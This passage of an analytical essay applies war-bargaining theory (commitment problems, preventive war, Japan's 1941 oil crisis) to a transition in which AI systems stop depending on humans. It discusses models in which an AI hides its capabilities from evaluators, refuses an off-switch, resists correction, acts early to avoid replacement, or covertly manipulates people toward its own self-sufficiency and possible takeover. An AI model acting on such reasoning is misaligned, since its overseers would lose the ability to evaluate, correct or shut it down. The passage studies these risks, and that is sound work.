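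In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues explain how people might gradually lose their position. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people to work, pay taxes and take part, and that this reason weakens as AI replaces people in these roles. A government that got most of its revenue from AI companies, for example, would have less need to keep its citizens prosperous. This could happen without anyone planning it or any AI system rebelling, if each company or government adopts AI because its competitors do.

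Losing influence is different from depending on AI to survive. People might have no say in government but still know how to grow their food, or they might rely on AI systems for food while keeping firm control of those systems. But the same gradual replacement of human workers can cause both problems, because people who no longer do a job lose the bargaining power that came with it and, after a generation, the skill.

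In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra says farm yields would probably fall by well over 90% if people gave up their machines and farmed like medieval peasants. Billions of people already depend on tractors, but today a farmer can drive one. If AI systems had driven every tractor for forty years, losing the AI systems would be almost as bad as losing the tractors, at least until people learned to drive them again. A society could avoid this by keeping manual controls and training enough people to use them, although that would cost money every year, even when nothing went wrong.

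The answer to each question in the table depends partly on how many humans or AI systems would have to survive without the other. If every AI system failed in a heavily automated world, some people could survive by farming with hand tools, but not eight billion of them. Similarly, a tiny AI population with a few solar panels and a repair robot might keep running for years after humans were gone, though a large one could not.

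AI systems might also become like units in Waltz's sense before they became self-sufficient. Singapore makes its own laws and defends itself, though it imports most of its food. An AI population that governed itself, guarded its data centres and ran some mines and factories might likewise perform the same functions as people, even if it still bought a tenth of its parts from them. Self-sufficiency is a stricter condition than Waltz sets, but it matters here because it removes each side's need for the other, which sharing the same functions does not do by itself.

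### Alike but unequal in strength

Two actors can do the same tasks and still differ enormously in strength, as Gambia and the United States do in Waltz's example. An AI population that had only just become self-sufficient might be the weaker side. Cotra's newsletter post is useful on this point because it distinguishes three milestones for any industry:

- adequacy, when machines can first produce something without people, however little;
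- parity, when removing AI would first reduce output more than removing people would;
- supremacy, when removing people would first increase output.

Cotra applies them to both AI research and AI production, which covers the chips, factories, power stations and everything else that AI systems need. The next table illustrates them with invented numbers for AI production, where people and AI systems working together produce 100 units.

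| Milestone | Output without people | Output without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | 2 | 70 |
| Parity | 40 | 38 |
| Supremacy | 105 | 5 |

At adequacy, θ would be only about 0.02 in this example, but the AI population might still survive on a smaller scale. Suppose it has a million chips, of which 9% fail each year, and can make only 20,000 new ones a year without people. The fleet would shrink, because 90,000 chips would fail in the first year, until it reached about 222,000 chips and failures had fallen to 20,000 a year. Such a population could survive without people, but it would be very weak in a conflict, since people could still make far more chips.

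At supremacy, people would only get in the way, as they do when they try to help a chess computer. Cotra thinks AI systems could reach this stage in AI production only after mastering such a wide range of physical and scientific skills that people could contribute to almost no measurable goal in the physical world. These goals include mining, launching spacecraft and blowing things up. She expects every country to rely on a fully automated military by then, and thinks AI systems could easily seize control of the world if they chose to.

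How long the weak stage would last is uncertain. Cotra expects AI research to reach adequacy within a couple of years, parity roughly two years later, and supremacy within another year. She thinks the resulting systems would need far less data than today's to learn physical skills, so the remaining work would mainly be building enough robots and deploying AI in enough places. Lee's experience with delivery robots suggests that this work could take much longer than the research.

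Cotra's description of a world with fully automated armies also suggests that humans would be in the bottom right of the table, dependent on AI, by the time AI reached supremacy. But AI could reach supremacy even if humans did not depend on it. The people of North Sentinel Island, in the Bay of Bengal, feed and house themselves and drive away visitors. India claims the island and could easily occupy it, but chooses to leave them alone. Neither needs the other to survive, yet the islanders' independence would not protect them if India changed its policy.

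## What happens while dependence is shrinking

India was already far stronger than the people of North Sentinel Island when it decided to leave them alone. Humans might instead watch AI systems overtake them, knowing that they could win a conflict now but would probably lose one in a few years. That could make the transition from dependence to self-sufficiency more dangerous than the periods before and after it.

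### The commitment problem

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why countries fight when some peaceful deal would almost always leave both better off. One of his answers is the commitment problem. A country whose power is growing can't credibly promise to keep today's terms, because once it is stronger it could demand more, and no authority can hold it to its word. Its rival may therefore fight while it still has a good chance of winning.

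Suppose humans and an AI population dispute a prize worth 1 in each of two periods, and whoever wins a war keeps the prize from then on. Fighting reduces humans' payoff by 0.15, and their probability of winning is 0.7 now but only 0.2 later. Their expected payoff from fighting now is 2 × 0.7 − 0.15, or 1.25. If humans keep the peace, they get at most the whole prize in the first period. In the second, the AI population only has to give humans what they could expect from fighting then, which is 0.2 − 0.15, or 0.05. Peace is worth at most 1.05, so humans do better to fight now.

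Both sides would prefer a lasting deal to war. If war also reduces the AI population's payoff by 0.15, the AI population can expect 0.45 from fighting now. Giving humans 70% of the prize in both periods would be worth 1.4 to them and 0.6 to the AI population. But in the second period the AI population could cut the human share from 70% to 5%, and humans know this in advance.

If humans still had a 0.5 probability of winning later, peace could be worth up to 1.35, and they would have no reason to fight. They would also have no reason to fight if their chances stayed the same. At 0.7 in both periods, peace can be worth 1.55, compared with 1.25 for war. At 0.2 in both periods, peace can be worth 1.05, compared with 0.25 for war, so a population that would probably lose a war in either period has little reason to start one, even though it may live badly.

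Fearon stresses that the declining side fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival has grown, even if it expects no attack. Humans might therefore act against AI systems that they trusted never to kill anyone, if they expected those systems to end up with most of the land and energy. They might also take steps much milder than war, such as closing data centres or banning robot factories.

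History gives the argument moderate support. Fearon quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor's claim that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. But Fearon is more cautious about 1914, when German leaders feared Russia's growing army but seem to have hoped that Russia would back down over Serbia. Their fear made them accept a greater risk of war but probably did not cause the war by itself. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons until 1949, and it did not attack the Soviet Union even though it expected the Soviets to build them too.

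### Gradual and sudden shifts

How large does the shift in power have to be? Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, shows that bargaining breaks down when the shift within one period is larger than what the two sides together would save by not fighting. Suppose a war destroys a fraction *d* of everything at stake, and both sides care almost as much about the future as about the present. If one side's probability of winning is about to rise by Δ, its rival will fight when

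Δ(1 − *d*) > *d*.

If a war would destroy a fifth of what is at stake, a sudden shift of more than 25 percentage points meets the condition. Five separate shifts of 10 points total 50 points, but none of them is large enough to meet it.

Human leverage may shrink abruptly even if companies introduce robots gradually, as they probably will. AI systems would need people until robots had learned the last indispensable jobs, and could then lose most of that need within months. Powell discusses a similar effect with territory. Countries can often adjust to small concessions without fighting, but giving up a mountain pass may shift far more power than giving up the same area of farmland. The comparison with robots is an inference, and the shift might be less abrupt because nobody would be sure which jobs were the last.

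The side that is gaining strength normally has reason to wait. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, note that Fearon's and Powell's models predict that rising states will avoid war, although Germany and Japan were weak and rising when they fought in the Second World War. AI systems might not wait either. Unless its successor shares its goals, a model whose owner plans to replace it next year has little to gain from the growing strength of AI systems in general, so it may have the same motive to act early as a declining state.

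### Why the two sides might misjudge each other

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein applies this theory to humans and AI systems of roughly human-level power, and concludes that war between them is unusually likely. He expects large shifts in power because AI systems improve as developers use more data and computing power, sometimes gain new abilities suddenly, and may eventually improve themselves.

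The first of these trends is smooth, so it worries him less than sudden jumps do. The evidence for jumps is disputed. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that many of them come from scoring methods that give no credit for nearly right answers. But a smooth improvement can still produce a jump in power if it takes a model past some practical threshold, such as being able to repair a robot without help.

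Goldstein's other main concern is poor information. Suppose humans think they have a 70% chance of winning, the AI systems think their own chance is 60%, and a war would destroy a fifth of the prize. Humans expect 56% of the original prize from fighting, and the AI systems expect 48%. These shares add up to 104%, so no division will satisfy both sides, even if neither side's power is changing.

He gives many reasons to expect such disagreements. Test scores don't translate into a chance of winning a conflict, nobody has fought a war of this kind before, and AI systems may analyse the evidence differently from people. Humans may be overconfident, since many doubt that an AI system could ever be more than a tool. Once fighting began, it could be hard to limit. Human armies sometimes spare each other's cities, but AI systems may have no cities or civilians for people to spare in return, and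 their data centres may be in the middle of human cities.

A side that knows its own strength may be unable to reveal it. In Fearon's example, Russia refused to compromise with Japan in 1904 because its leaders were almost certain they would win a war. Japan's chief of staff thought his side had an even chance if it attacked at once. But the Russians would not have believed Japan's claims about how good its army was, and Japan would have ruined its plans by explaining them.

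AI systems could have a stronger reason for secrecy. Mohseni shows that if people would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, every capable AI that aims to keep running would benefit from appearing weaker, whether or not it means them harm. If evaluators catch half of all attempts to hide ability, and continuing to run has a value of 10 to the AI, then hiding benefits it as long as the burden of hiding is less than 5 on the same scale. Evaluators would then learn little from their tests, and discovering that an AI had hidden its abilities would not show that it was hostile. An AI system might also hide how little it depends on people, for example by concealing that it could already run a power station with the robots its owner had bought.

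### Halting a transition that could benefit both sides

Mohseni also includes a version of the commitment problem. Humans first reach an agreement with an AI that still depends on them. They can then halt the move to a more capable and independent AI, which keeps the first agreement in place, or allow it and bargain again from a weaker position. They halt if they expect the new agreement to be worse for them than the first.

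In one example, the AI gives human welfare a weight of 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. The first agreement gives humans all the resources and a payoff of about 0.95, compared with 0.63 before AI. The transition would make the AI fifty times as capable and make resources more productive for humans. If humans kept 40% of the resources, their payoff would rise to 0.98, and the AI would have the other 60% for its own goals. But if the AI no longer needed people and had nearly all the bargaining power, the human payoff could fall to about 0.13. Without a binding promise, humans are right to halt the transition, although both sides then lose the gains they could have shared.

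Mohseni varied the later AI's independence and bargaining power. When the AI gave no weight to human welfare, humans halted and left both sides worse off in 65% of cases. This rose to 86% when the weight was 0.8, because an AI that cares about people offers them a better first agreement, so they have more to lose by moving on from it. These harmful halts disappeared only when the weight was above about 0.995. The numbers depend on the values Mohseni chose, but they suggest that making an AI somewhat more trustworthy could leave people less willing to let it become independent.

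The example assumes that humans can halt the transition if they want to. In practice, many companies and governments would have to stop at the same time.

### What could bind a stronger AI

Mohseni argues that laws can protect people who have lost their leverage only if something else enforces those laws. The enforcer could be another AI, in which case people would depend on how much that AI cared about them. It could also be a constraint inside the AI itself, but that is a form of alignment, the problem the promise was supposed to avoid. Either safeguard would work best if people set it up while they could still halt the transition, because its terms would reflect each side's strength at that time. It would also have to withstand an AI that might later be clever enough to get around it.

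A rising power can make its promise more believable by giving up some of its new strength. Fearon interprets the old European practice of "compensation" this way. A state that gained territory was expected to let its rivals gain some too, which gave them less reason to attack it. AI systems could similarly leave robot factories under human control, or accept a limit on the number of robots. This would work only while people could detect secret factories.

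But handing over a source of power can be frightening. In 1939 Finland refused to give Stalin a few tiny islands near Leningrad, partly because the Finns believed he would use the advantage to demand more. The Soviet Union invaded, although Fearon thinks both sides wanted to avoid a costly war. Goldstein similarly argues that an AI that accepts an off-switch becomes weaker in every later dispute, so it may refuse one even if it has no objection to what people want today.

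Humans could instead try to commit in advance to fighting later. In the two-period example, a later war would be worth 0.8 − 0.15, or 0.65, to the AI population, so it would give up as much as 0.35 of the later prize to avoid one. If humans could commit to fighting unless they received 0.35, peace would be worth 1.35 to them and they would not need to fight now. Without such a commitment, they would back down for 0.05, because fighting would get them no more. A mechanism that automatically cut the power when an AI broke an agreement might make the threat believable, but a false alarm could then start the conflict it was meant to prevent.

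Slowing the change is less dramatic and probably more practical. If the human chance of winning fell only to 0.4 instead of 0.2, peace could be worth as much as fighting. Goldstein recommends limiting how fast AI capabilities grow, preventing AI systems from improving other AI systems, and increasing trade, since a rising power that profits from trade has less reason to demand new terms. But trade would be a poor safeguard in this transition, because AI systems would have less to buy from people as robots took over the work.

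### Expected trade and Japan's oil

The political scientist Dale Copeland, in *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015), argues that whether interdependence leads to peace or war depends on how much trade states expect in the future, not on how much they have now. A state that expects to keep buying what it needs has good reason to stay at peace, while one that expects to lose access to raw materials and markets has more reason to start a crisis. The review essay *Trade Expectations and Great Power Conflict* reports considerable evidence for both the liberal view that interdependence promotes peace and the realist view that it makes states vulnerable and tempts them to seize what they need. Copeland's argument would help explain why the evidence supports both views.

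Japan is an important test. In 1941 it bought about four fifths of its oil from the United States. After Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina in July, the American government froze Japan's assets and then released no money for oil. Britain and the Dutch authorities in the East Indies took similar measures. Japan had stored enough oil for perhaps two years, or less in a major war. In December it attacked Pearl Harbor and invaded Southeast Asia, where it soon captured the Dutch oilfields.

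The timing fits Copeland's theory well. Japan had depended on American oil for years without attacking the United States, and it attacked within months of losing the prospect of buying more.

Historians disagree about how the cut-off came about. Jonathan Utley argued that officials under Dean Acheson at the State Department turned a flexible freeze into a full embargo that President Roosevelt had not ordered. Marc Trachtenberg thinks the embargo was deliberate policy. ChinaTalk's *What the Lead Up to Pearl Harbor Says About US-China Relations Today*, an interview with the historian Michael Barnhart, describes fights between American agencies over how to apply financial sanctions and export controls. It also says that each government fundamentally misunderstood the other.

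It is also unclear how much of the conflict oil explains. Barnhart's own book traces Japan's search for economic self-reliance back to 1919. By 1941 Japan had been fighting in China for four years, and the United States wanted it to withdraw. Japan's expansion, which was partly an attempt to depend less on others, thus helped bring about the embargo. The United States was also building a much larger navy, so Japanese leaders expected their chances in a war to get worse even apart from oil, as in Fearon's theory. Fear of losing trade better explains why Japan attacked in 1941 than why the two countries were enemies.

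AI systems that relied on people for chips would be in a position somewhat like Japan's. If people threatened to stop supplying new chips, the systems would have time to look for another source, by force if necessary, which they would not have if people threatened to cut off their electricity. But Japan had an army and a navy that could seize oilfields, while AI systems without robots or human allies could not seize and run a chip factory.

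The case suggests that keeping leverage over AI systems carries a risk, because an AI that constantly expects its supplies to be cut off has the most reason to prepare for a conflict. People could reduce this danger by stating clearly which behaviour would end the supply and continuing it otherwise. They would also need to control their own officials and companies, since an AI could not easily tell a delayed shipment of chips from the start of an embargo.

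People could also end up in Japan's position. If they came to rely on AI systems for food or medicine while robots were making those systems self-sufficient, they could reasonably expect worse terms each year. By Copeland's reasoning, they might start a crisis even though trade was at its highest level ever.

### Who gains from faster automation

An AI system that aims to keep operating gains from robots that can replace human workers, because people could then no longer stop it by refusing to work. Humans as a group gain from keeping control of a few inputs that AI systems need. But individual companies may gain from automating those inputs, even if this reduces humans' collective leverage.

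Suppose 100 companies each supply something AI systems need. A company earns 10 by replacing its workers with robots, but this reduces everyone's combined leverage by 50, and the loss is spread evenly over the 100 companies. Each company loses 0.5 from its own decision, so it gains 9.5 overall. If they all do it, each earns 10 but loses 50. These numbers are invented, and in reality most of the loss would fall on people who own no part of the companies, which would make the companies even less likely to hold back.

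Managers need not be reckless for this dependence to shrink. A chip manufacturer that kept its human technicians so that AI systems would still need people would have higher costs than its competitors, and AI systems would still become independent if those competitors automated. Governments face the same problem with other countries. They could agree to keep people in certain essential jobs, but a country that broke the agreement would get cheaper chips and electricity.

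Cotra expects AI companies, chip factories and makers of chipmaking equipment to automate as soon as they can, because automation would make their work faster and cheaper. AI companies are already trying to automate as much of their own research as possible, and she guesses that chip designers are doing the same with AI design tools. If AI systems take several more years to gain the abilities needed for full self-sufficiency, she thinks earlier systems will have automated much of the industry by then, and companies will quickly fit the latest systems into the same workflows.

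This would be convenient for the companies but dangerous by Powell's reasoning, since AI systems might quickly stop depending on people. If each generation of AI instead took over some of the essential jobs, people would have more warning and could renegotiate as they went.

Misaligned AI systems might also speed up the process themselves. Cotra points out that they could manipulate or coerce people into building what they needed, perhaps in secret. A model that attempted a takeover in the near future would probably have to make itself less dependent on people, so people could watch for signs of this. But the signs could be hard to recognize, because an AI that recommended buying more robots would often be giving its owner good business advice.

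### Whether AI systems would be safer once they needed nobody

Matthew Barnett, whose argument Mohseni discusses, thinks an AI that no longer needs humans also has less reason to harm them. An AI that depends on power-station workers has a reason to control them. If robots can do that work, it may be able to leave people alone. Providing for people who want only a comfortable life would also cost a rich AI very little, so an AI with limited goals would have little reason to take what they had.

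If Barnett is right, the end of the transition could be safer than the middle. An AI might become able to survive without people while they could still shut it down. It would then have one less reason to protect them but would still have a reason to fear them. It would lose that reason to fear them once they could no longer threaten it.

Mohseni accepts that Barnett's argument holds if an AI has limited goals and people want only to live comfortably. An AI with unlimited goals could still outbid people for land and energy.

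People may want to be able to correct AI systems as well as live comfortably, but an AI with limited goals might willingly feed everyone and still resist letting them change those goals. In Mohseni's model, the more effective the supervision, the more an AI has to care about people to accept it, because effective supervision is more likely to change what the AI does.

Barnett's argument also affects what people should do before the transition is over. In the two-period example, humans fight now because they expect only 0.05 in the second period. If they expected the AI population to voluntarily leave them at least 0.25 of the prize, peace would be worth at least as much to them as fighting. But they would have to believe this while they could still win. The AI systems' behaviour up to then would be poor evidence, because systems that still needed people would have reason to treat them well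 whatever they planned to do later.
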